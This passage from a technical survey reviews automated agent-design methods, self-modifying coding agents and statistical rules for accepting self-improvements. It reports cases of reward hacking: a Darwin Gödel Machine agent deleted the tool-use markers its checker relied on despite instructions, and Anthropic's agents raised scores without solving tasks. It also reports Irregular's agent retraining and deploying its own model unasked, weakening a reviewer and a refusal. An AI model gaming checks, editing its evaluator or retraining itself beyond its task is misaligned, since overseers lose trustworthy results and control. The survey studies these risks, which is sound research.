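*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), gives the designer more freedom. The designer is a language model that writes the entire program for a new agent. It describes an idea, turns it into code and checks twice that the design is new. The system then tests the agent and adds it to an archive, which the designer reads before its next attempt. The designer is told to look for interesting designs as well as high scores, because part of a mediocre design may be useful in a later agent. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas from the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds.

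In August 2024, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to design agents that ran on GPT-3.5, and reported large gains on two of four benchmarks. The best new agent scored 79.4 on reading comprehension, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent, and solved 53.4 percent of mathematics problems, against 39.0 percent. On the other two benchmarks, which tested science and general knowledge, its lead was about as large as the margin of error.

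Later tests were less favourable. When AFlow's researchers ran ADAS with GPT-4o mini, its agents averaged 67.2 and did worse than a single model call on five of the six benchmarks. That comparison comes from a competitor, but El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, also found a problem with the archive. Over three runs on four benchmarks, the best hand-designed agent averaged 49.0. The best agent from an ADAS-style search, in which the designer sees all its earlier attempts, averaged 52.2. When the designer saw the original hand-designed agents but none of its own attempts, the average rose to 55.9. Showing it just the seven best designs so far gave 55.2.

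### Changing the connections

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, search a smaller space. They represent a team as a graph and improve both the prompts at the nodes and the connections between nodes. They use reinforcement learning to choose the connections. Each possible connection has a probability, and the program samples many graphs, scores them, and raises the probability of connections that appear in the successful ones. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of GPTSwarm for comparison, in which each connection started at 10 percent and the program sampled 20 graphs per round.

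In the shop, such a search might find that the router never needs to read the reviewer's messages. Cutting that link would save money without making refunds more accurate. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested GPTSwarm against its own method. Optimising the graph mostly made a fully connected team cheaper to run, and it improved the team's scores less than better prompts did.

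### A new workflow for each task

AFlow, ADAS and GPTSwarm each settle on one workflow for a whole set of tasks, so a question about opening hours may go through the same steps as a disputed refund. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that builds a workflow for each request. The "agentic supernet" is a set of building blocks arranged in layers, with a probability for each block in each layer. The blocks include step-by-step reasoning, tool use and debate between agents. A small neural network takes the request as input and selects blocks one layer at a time. It can stop early, so the question about opening hours might need only one model call, while the disputed refund might need a calculation, a debate and a review.

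Training aims to maximise

U − λC

where U is the quality of the answer, C is its cost in tokens, and λ determines how much quality the system will give up to save money. AFlow's score has no cost term, so its search has no reason to prefer the cheaper of two equally accurate workflows. In February 2025, the researchers reported results 0.54 to 11.82 percent better than those of existing multi-agent systems, at 6 to 45 percent of the running cost. MAS-GPT, another method from 2025, trains a language model to write a multi-agent system for each query, as El and colleagues describe.

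A workflow chosen at the start can turn out to be wrong halfway through. For example, the refund agent may learn only after looking up the order that the headphones came from a bundle. *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a plan with step-by-step choices. Its system, MACA, first estimates which agents and connections are likely to be useful for a task, then chooses the next agent within those limits after each step. In May 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues reported that MACA scored 8.42 percent higher on average than other adaptive teams, with 43.19 percent fewer tokens. *HierFlow* (2026) goes further and runs a small tree search for each part of a task while the task is under way. A customer would have to wait for that search to finish, and the system would need some way to score a partial solution before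 anyone knows the right refund.

### Adding and retiring agents

The methods described so far arrange agents from an existing set or write them before deployment. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) can add new agents while it is running. It manages simulations of energy use in buildings, with a coordinating agent, 11 specialists and 72 tools. Each specialist has an "agent card", a short file that states its role, its limits and the tools it may use. If no specialist can handle a request, the coordinator can write a card for a new specialist or add tools to an existing card.

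The researchers tested OptAgent in 3,975 runs, but they give no separate result for hiring, so its benefit is unknown. Their other results suggest that hiring may lead to more failures, because an agent whose card grows has more tools to choose from, and choosing and using several tools caused more failures than coordinating several agents. Hiring also weakens a safeguard, because the list of permitted tools no longer limits an agent if the coordinator can extend it. In the shop, a coordinator that could not complete a refund might give the router access to payments.

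OptAgent has a rule for adding agents but none for removing them. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, proposes a theory of both, borrowed from the economics of growth. Agents belong to families, such as planners or reviewers, which compete for computing power and memory. Let Nⱼ be the number of agents in family j, and let Vⱼ be the value that one more of them would add, minus the cost of keeping it. The family then changes at the rate

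dNⱼ/dt = Vⱼ · Nⱼ

If another refund agent would save the shop more than it costs, Vⱼ is positive and the family grows. Each new agent saves less than the last, until Vⱼ reaches zero and growth stops. If demand for refunds falls, Vⱼ becomes negative and the system retires agents.

Garnier proves that a stable number of agents can exist, but also that a system may have several equilibria, or that its families of agents may grow and shrink in cycles even when demand is steady. The February 2026 paper supports these results with numerical examples, not working agents. The optimality result also assumes that the coordinator knows how productive each family is and how the families affect one another. A real shop would have to estimate the value of adding a refund agent, using the same incomplete feedback that makes other updates unreliable.

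### What a search costs

The search has to run each candidate workflow to score it. With 20 rounds, five runs per round and 50 old refund requests, AFlow would handle 5,000 requests to produce one workflow. It would have to use old records because the shop can't refund the same customer 100 times. But if a candidate asks a new question, those records won't show how the customer would have answered. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one 20-round AFlow search. Longer tasks and more expensive models would increase that cost.

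El and colleagues measured whether such spending pays off. Suppose a search costs C₀, and its workflow then costs C₁ per request and answers a share p₁ correctly. Over n requests, each correct answer costs

(C₀/n + C₁) / p₁

The search breaks even when the new workflow's cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, falls to that of the old workflow. If the old workflow costs 10 cents per request and gets 80 percent right, a correct answer costs 12.5 cents. If a $44 search finds a workflow that costs 10.5 cents per request and gets 88 percent right, it breaks even after 8,800 requests. If the new workflow costs 12 cents per request instead, the search never breaks even, because each correct answer costs 13.6 cents before the search is counted. In the researchers' experiments with ADAS-style searches, the break-even point came at about 15,000 examples on two benchmarks, and the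 designed agents never broke even on the other two.

This measure leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can matter more than the cost of tokens. If each wrong refund costs the shop $5, the better workflow saves about 40 cents per request and repays the $44 after about 110 requests. A search is therefore easier to justify for refunds than for questions about opening hours, if the improvement is real and not luck from testing 20 candidates.

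The improvement may also not carry over to other tasks. Hu and colleagues took three agents designed for mathematics and tested them on a reading comprehension benchmark. The agents scored 70.4 to 71.9, better than any hand-designed agent but well below the 79.4 of an agent designed for that benchmark. On general-knowledge questions, they did about as well as the hand-designed agents.

A change of model can have a similar effect. AFlow found one workflow for programming problems using DeepSeek-V2.5 and another using GPT-4o mini. When both were run with GPT-4o mini, the DeepSeek workflow solved 90.8 percent of the problems and the GPT-4o mini workflow solved 94.7 percent. The difference is only about five problems, but it put the DeepSeek workflow slightly behind the best hand-designed methods. Hu and colleagues found that their best agent for GPT-3.5 needed a complicated feedback step, while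 stronger models did better with a simpler one. A team that upgrades its model may therefore have to repeat the search.

### Automated design and lifelong learning

Most of these methods stop learning before deployment.

| Method | What it changes | When | What stays the same in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Prompts and the code that links the steps | Before deployment | The whole workflow |
| ADAS | An agent's whole program | Before deployment | The whole program |
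| GPTSwarm | Prompts and connections | Before deployment | The whole graph |
| Agentic supernet | The building blocks used for a task | At the start of each task | The trained generator |
| MAS-GPT | The multi-agent system written for a task | At the start of each task | The trained generator |
| OptAgent | Specialists and their permitted tools | During use | The coordinator and the overall set of tools |
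| Agentic Hives | The number of agents in each family | During use, in theory | The families and the growth rule |

AFlow, ADAS and GPTSwarm automate an engineer's work, but they produce a fixed pipeline. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticises GPTSwarm because its final graph can't adapt to different users and requests.

The supernet and MAS-GPT vary their workflows from task to task, which makes them easier to mistake for lifelong learners. But if the generator stays frozen, it treats the thousandth bundle request like the first, however many refunds the clerk has corrected in between. *Waggle* (2026) used a similar method, G-Designer, this way, generating a new graph for each task with no further training. OptAgent comes closer to lifelong learning because a new card can remain available for later requests. But it writes the card because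 a tool or skill is missing, not because it has learned that an earlier design worked badly.

Designers could turn automated design into lifelong learning by repeating the search on the system's recent tasks. In the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), AFlow would be f, the past month's logs would be τ, and the clerk's corrections would be r. *FlowScout* (2026) already uses records of past tasks to guide its workflow search. Hu and colleagues list continual improvement after deployment as future work. Qi and colleagues found in 2026 that existing multi-agent systems still largely could not turn a diagnosed failure into a structural change.

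Repeating the search would repeat its costs. If the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a month and searches again every three months, each workflow will handle only 6,000 requests before the next search, too few for one that needs 8,800 to break even. The shop would also have to keep old cases in the test. If it used only last month's requests and few of them involved bundles, the search could remove the bundle specialist without lowering the score.

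## How do agents rewrite their own code and models?

ADAS uses a language model to write new agents, but those agents never improve the program that designs them. A self-modifying agent edits its own parts, and the effects depend on how fundamental those parts are.

The shallowest edits change the code around the model, often called the scaffold: the tools, the prompts and the program that controls when to call the model. The shop's refund agent might rewrite the program that looks up orders. A deeper edit changes the improvement procedure, which analyzes the agent's failures and selects what to try next. If that procedure used only requests that the clerk had corrected, the agent might add customers' complaints. The deepest edits change the model weights. They require training and can alter everything the model does, including tasks it already did well.

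### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove that an extra search tool will make a coding agent better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

Their first agent combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout. Each round produced one new agent:

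1. The program picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the original agent.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's test logs and describes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
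5. The program keeps any child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight w divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 20 percent of its tasks and has four children, the second solves 50 percent and has nine, and the third solves 40 percent and has none. Their chances are about 3, 15 and 82 percent. The program usually selects the third agent because the second, despite its higher score, has already had nine chances to produce something better.

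The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have confirmed are solvable, and on Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, and it chose from several attempts at a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the comparison with reduced versions of the method is now more informative than the scores.

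| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. In the SWE-bench run, self-edits left only 51.3 percent of the children still able to edit code. Without older versions to return to, one poor edit hampers every version after it. The archive also let the search continue from agents that scored below their parents, which happened twice in the winning agent's ancestry. Always editing the best agent, similar to the approach in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), misses such routes.

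Letting each agent edit itself, instead of having the original agent make every edit, added 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. This gain is the evidence for self-improvement itself, but the evidence is thin. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the researchers tested the full method's stability only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

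The new code also helped some models much more than others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with o3-mini, the evolved code raised the score by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the loop to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. Their checker relied on special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was faking. One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The runner-up, at 1.67, had improved without cheating, so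 a program that deployed the top scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated. The agents could not see the checker's code in this experiment. The researchers found that cheating was more common when they could.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents partly by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

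### Editing the improvement procedure

People wrote the instructions that o1 follows in the second step of the loop, and the agents can't change them. The method also assumes that agents get better at editing themselves as they get better at their tasks. This is plausible for coding agents, because editing themselves is a coding task. But an agent that handles refunds could become excellent at that without getting better at programming.

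*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which reads earlier results and edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. In the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), the procedure f becomes part of θ, so it can change too.

The researchers kept the archive and tried the system on two tasks outside coding. The agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and it wrote the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on held-out tests.

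| Method | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original machine, but their lead over the hand-adapted version could have been due to chance. The method therefore saved people the work of adapting the procedure, but it did not clearly produce better agents than people could. The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 also exaggerates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have been correct about half the time. On coding, where the original machine's assumption holds, the two methods made similar gains.

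A better test of the idea is whether an evolved method for improving agents also works on a new task. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze them, and let each make up to 50 new agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the unevolved meta agent with the same allowance. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the useful skill was in the meta agent, which makes the changes.

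But the advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs, and there is little evidence that earlier experience improved the final result. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system with earlier experience reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

The hyperagents wrote code to track scores across versions and began to store conclusions for later rounds. Both changes resemble the memory systems that people have designed for agents. According to one stored note, the latest version accepted 94 percent of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next edit gave the reviewer explicit grounds for rejection.

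In the main experiments, a hyperagent could not change how the program chose parents or scored children, so the researchers kept control of the feedback r in the update rule. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this made the experiments safer and more stable. They do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

### Agents that evolve as a group

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many agents, but each one learns only from its own history. If one branch invents a good search tool and another a good editing tool, the two tools may never end up in the same agent. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents from different branches read each other's records before they edit themselves.

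Their system chooses a group of parents that are both capable and different from the others. It represents each agent i by a list zᵢ of ones and zeros that shows which of a set of test tasks the agent solved. The distance between two agents is

d(i, j) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (|zᵢ| |zⱼ|)

If two agents solve 25 tasks each and have 20 of them in common, the distance is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most like it, and the system ranks agents by

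score(i) = αᵢ · √novelty(i)

where αᵢ is again the share of tasks solved. An agent that solves 50 percent with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15, and so ranks above an agent that solves 60 percent with a novelty of 0.04, which scores 0.12. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance too easily.

The two highest-ranked agents become the parents. For each parent, the system collects the edits that produced its present code. It also randomly chooses a task the parent failed and collects the attempt, its full log, and the test result. The system pools both parents' records, and a model reads them and writes directions for each parent. Each parent then edits its own code to produce a child, which enters the archive if it runs and can do basic coding.

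On SWE-bench Verified, the group method's score rose from 20.0 to 71.0 percent. The comparison system, which Weng and colleagues based on the design of the Darwin Gödel Machine, reached 56.7 percent after producing the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the group method's score rose from 38.2 to 88.3 percent, while the comparison system reached 68.3 percent.

The rise of 51 points is a poor measure of self-improvement because part of it may come from a change of model. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the SWE-bench run and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The new code made some difference, since Weng and colleagues found that the evolved agent beat the original whichever model both agents used. The lead over the comparison system is more informative because both systems changed models at the same point.

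The two headline scores behind that 14.3-point lead, 71.0 and 56.7 percent, seem to come from different sets of tasks. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and 71.0 percent is exactly 355 of them, but no whole number of successes out of 500 gives 56.7 percent. That score does match 34 out of 60, and the earlier stages of testing used 60 tasks. No result out of 60 gives 71.0 percent. With 60 tasks, the margin of error is more than 12 points either way.

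Other results make it less likely that the lead is due to chance. The fifth-best agent in the group system solved 58.3 percent of tasks, compared with 45.0 percent for its counterpart, and the two Polyglot scores are 20 points apart. All four scores are consistent with a 60-task test. Still, Weng and colleagues don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs of the main experiment, and repeating it would be expensive, at about $13,000 per method for SWE-bench.

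The paper does not show how much of the lead comes from sharing, because it has no ablation that switches off sharing and leaves everything else the same. The comparison system does not share, but it also picks one parent at a time instead of a group chosen for novelty, so some of the benefit could come from better parents.

The history of the tools supports sharing more directly. The researchers identified nine important tool features that appeared during the runs. The best agent in the group system had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent in the comparison system had five, and the four it lacked had all appeared in other branches. It drew on nine earlier agents, while the group system's best agent drew on 17.

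Weng and colleagues deliberately broke agents. A broken agent repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average when it had access to a working agent's records, compared with 5.0 rounds alone. There were only five trials, but the ranges did not overlap. The result is unsurprising, since the working agent came from the same parent group and did not have the bug. If the whole group had inherited the bug, the broken agent would have had no working example to learn from.

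These results seem to conflict with the memory experiments of Wu and colleagues, where private memory slightly beat shared memory. This may be because Wu and colleagues tested agents with different roles, whereas the evolving agents all do the same work, so a good editing tool is useful to all of them. The evolving agents also work as a team only during evolution, and afterward one agent solves each task alone. The experiments do not test whether agents with different roles could improve one another in the same way.

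The evolved agent nearly matched the best reproducible open human-designed agent on SWE-bench Verified, where the latter solved 71.8 percent of the tasks. But the human-designed agent ran on GPT-5, so the comparison reflects differences in the models as well as the code. The winning edits on SWE-bench added 9,663 lines of code, and Weng and colleagues warn that such systems may become hard to understand fully.

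### Training on self-made tasks

None of these systems changes its model's weights. Reinforcement learning can change them, but it normally needs tasks with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate its own tasks.

The tasks concern small computer programs. Each has a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model must work out one of the three from the others. In the third kind of task, where the missing part is the program, it sees several examples. Training repeats a short loop:

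1. The model proposes a program and an input, after seeing a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to make something different.
2. A code executor runs the program to obtain the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results on a second run.
3. The same model tries to solve the task several times.
4. The executor checks the answers, and training rewards the model both for proposing a useful task and for solving it.

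If the model solves a proposed task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The model learns nothing from a task it always solves, and it has no successes to learn from if it never solves the task. Proposing a task that it solves in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75. As the model improves, hard tasks become easy and stop earning a reward, so it has to propose harder ones.

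The training loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Training raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics and coding benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected examples, scored 48.6. The Qwen model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the self-made tasks involved only code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

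"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The Qwen model had already learned from a large body of existing text, and the researchers chose the kinds of task and built the executor that checks the answers. The executor is essential because it rejects wrong answers, however persuasive they are. A shop could use the same approach to train a model to calculate bundle discounts, but not to judge when an angry customer deserves an exception, because no program can compute the correct answer to that.

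Zhao and colleagues also reported that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which suggests that training only for correct answers can have side effects.

Designers can combine changes to an agent's code with training of its model. The system in *SIA-W* first improves its tools and prompts, then trains the model on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying criminal charges, the combination scored 16 points higher than code changes alone. Researchers are also giving agents access to the training process. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a network during training and can change its data, objective or architecture. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) includes experiments in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself.

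### An agent that replaced its own model

In all of these experiments, people set out to build a system that would improve itself. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which tested whether an agent would change its own model during ordinary maintenance.

The experiment used a system that ran on its owner's computers with one open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download and modify. One copy of the model powered a coding agent. Another powered an application that translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented for the experiment. At first, the application got every test query wrong.

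The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the system. They did not mention training, changing the weights or deploying a new model. But the agent had access to everything it needed for those steps, along with the application's code and a way to test it.

The agent traced the errors to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new version. From then on, the new version ran both the application and every future copy of the coding agent, so the agent had changed itself as a side effect of fixing the errors.

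Irregular found that behaviour depended strongly on the agent's capability and surroundings. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

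The experiment shows that an agent can change itself without wanting to or being told to. Training is a normal way to improve a model, and an agent asked to make something work can choose the method. The experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary workplaces. An invented language that the model has never seen is an unusually good reason to train it, and many coding agents can't access the weights of the model they run on.

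In a team where the shop's router, refund agent and reviewer all ran on one model, an agent that retrained it to handle bundles would also change the reviewer that is supposed to catch its mistakes. In Irregular's tests, a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and in one demonstration it no longer refused something it had learned to refuse. Irregular points out that an organisation might give an agent permission to train models and permission to deploy them without ever approving the combination.

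### Self-improvement in AI laboratories

AI companies also use their models to help build other models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

GPT-5.6 Sol only helped with a training process that the company ran, and the training changed the smaller model's weights, not GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when a model helps to train its own successor, people can still decide whether to release that successor. In this case, f in the update rule is the whole company, including its staff.

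People also control the tests, and an experiment by Anthropic shows why they might want to. The company had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and returned only a score for each submission. The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem, especially on mathematics and coding tasks. Limiting submissions stopped this only at an extreme limit of around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

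## How can a system tell whether a change to itself helped, and undo it if not?

A system could prove that a change will help before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that would do this before each rewrite of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime than keeping the old code. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace even the searcher.

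If the machine keeps its old code, it continues to search, so the proof also has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber could therefore show that an accepted rewrite is the best one available, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching.

The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program, the rewards and the environment. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine has to forgo some real improvements. It also misses any that it can't prove in the time it has. To prove that a note about bundles will make refunds more accurate, the customer-service team would need axioms for how a language model reacts to the note and for what customers will write next month, and nobody has those. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out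 in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that Schmidhuber's design allows for uncertainty in principle, but that the model and the proof are hard to obtain in practice. Current systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore try a change and check the score.

### The best of 20 useless changes

Scores depend partly on luck. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 50 percent and tries 20 changes, none of which makes any difference. It runs each changed version on 100 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate, is

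√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. A single useless change scores 59 percent or more only about 4 percent of the time. But with 20 of them, the chance that at least one does so is about 60 percent, and the best score averages about 59. A system that keeps the winner will record a gain of nine points that doesn't exist.

The designer can catch this mistake by running the winner on another 100 tasks that played no part in choosing it. The winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over to these held-out tasks, so its expected score is 50. The held-out score also has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to show that a nine-point gain is missing but too large to distinguish a real three-point gain from none. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

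The held-out test becomes unreliable if the system keeps using it. Suppose the system runs a new search every week and tries each week's winner on the same 100 held-out tasks. If none of the winners helps, the best held-out score after 20 weeks will again be about 59, because the system is now selecting changes that got lucky on the held-out tasks as well.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of such errors. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, and testing over many rounds gives candidates more chances to pass by luck. Both would happen even with fresh tasks every time. The third cause is reusing the same tasks. If the program that proposes changes learns how earlier candidates did on the test, its later candidates start to fit those tasks. Standard corrections for multiple tests don't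 cover this, because they assume the candidates were designed without knowledge of the test results.

### Choosing by held-out score

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, measured how much a held-out check helps. Their agent rewrites a short text containing a strategy, skills and procedures. It replaces the best version of the text so far only if the new one scores strictly higher on tasks the agent hasn't practised on. They used simulated household chores to compare this agent with one that chose between versions by their scores on the practice tasks.

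| Version | Practice tasks used for selection | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | | 63.6% |
| Selection on practice tasks | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Selection on held-out tasks | | 67.3% |

Without the check, the system appeared to be perfect but was right two-thirds of the time. In this experiment, the check mostly corrected the estimate of the system's accuracy and improved the agent itself by only 0.6 points.

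On an online shopping benchmark, the check rejected every rewrite and kept the original agent, which scored 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that updates its notes without a held-out check, scored 0.136. Nguyen and colleagues credit their check with preventing a similar collapse. That's plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways too, and the researchers tested their method without the check only on the household tasks.

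Testing revisions on held-out tasks can also show no improvement. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a system revise the code around a model using 45 computer tasks, chose the best revision on ten others, and tested it on a further 34. Across three models, the average score was 63.2 percent both before and after. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and the third didn't change. The researchers conclude that the revisions overfitted the practice tasks. Ten tasks may also have been too few to identify the best revision, since a score near 63 percent on ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. The researchers found clear gains on long games, but the system revised its code for each game while playing it, so those gains don't show that revisions carry over to new tasks.

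### Limiting the chance of a bad change

Many systems keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares them to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones come out well. In one experiment, small Qwen models edited their own prompts when no real gain was available. When they kept any change that raised the score, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100 percent of which did not help, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

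PACE replaces the rule with a kind of bet. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores any task on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, for example after eight wins in a row or after ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. That limit holds no matter when the test stops, so the program can check the stake after every task and save money by stopping early in clear cases.

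That 5 percent applies to a single decision. A system that tests 100 useless changes can still expect to accept up to five of them. Wu and colleagues limit the error over the whole run instead. They divide a fixed error budget among the tests, for example by giving test number k a share of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however long the run. The first test gets 2.5 percent and the tenth about 0.045 percent. With PACE's bets, the tenth candidate would need 19 wins in a row to pass, compared with eight under a flat 5 percent limit. The guarantee also holds only if the system cannot edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. In the experiment on invented tool results, an agent did alter its own evaluator.

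Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that a limit on the whole run can stop nearly all progress. Their method, TRUST, gives a looser guarantee by limiting the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. It uses a language model to give promising candidates more of the error budget. They compared TRUST with the other rules on three benchmarks with two models, over 30 rounds and five repeats. The table shows averages across the six combinations of benchmark and model.

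| Rule for accepting a change | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that didn't help | Helpful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The two strictest rules accepted only three changes in total across all the runs. Surprisingly, the most lenient rule finished within 1.3 points of TRUST, even though nearly half the changes it accepted were useless or harmful. A few large improvements probably account for most of the gain, and those pass any reasonable test. But at some point in a typical run, the lenient rule's score fell about five points below an earlier level, while TRUST's score rarely dropped.

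TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. In the experiments, Gao and colleagues counted a loss as unacceptable only if it reached ten points, and allowed such losses in up to 30 percent of accepted changes. The guarantee also relies on a correction for reused test tasks, and they have no method for finding the correction's exact size from data.

To deal with reuse, Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, hides the scores from the proposing program and reveals only which candidate was accepted, if any. The program can still adapt to those decisions, but the number of possible histories is finite. If it has tried one candidate in each of ten rounds and two were accepted, there are 45 possible histories, one for each pair of rounds. REUSE reserves part of its error budget for every possible history, so the guarantee holds whichever one occurred.

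One test of REUSE used a program that classifies types of forest cover, with 200 rounds of changes and 30 repeats. With 2,000 test examples, REUSE made about 96 changes, all of them real improvements, and raised accuracy by 7.02 points. Keeping the best-looking candidate raised it by 7.04 points, but 75 of about 390 accepted changes didn't help. With another method, the share that didn't help reached 20.7 percent. Dividing the error budget evenly among all the tests also avoided false improvements, but it gained only 2.35 points because every test was strict from the start. REUSE is more lenient in early rounds, when large gains are easier to find.

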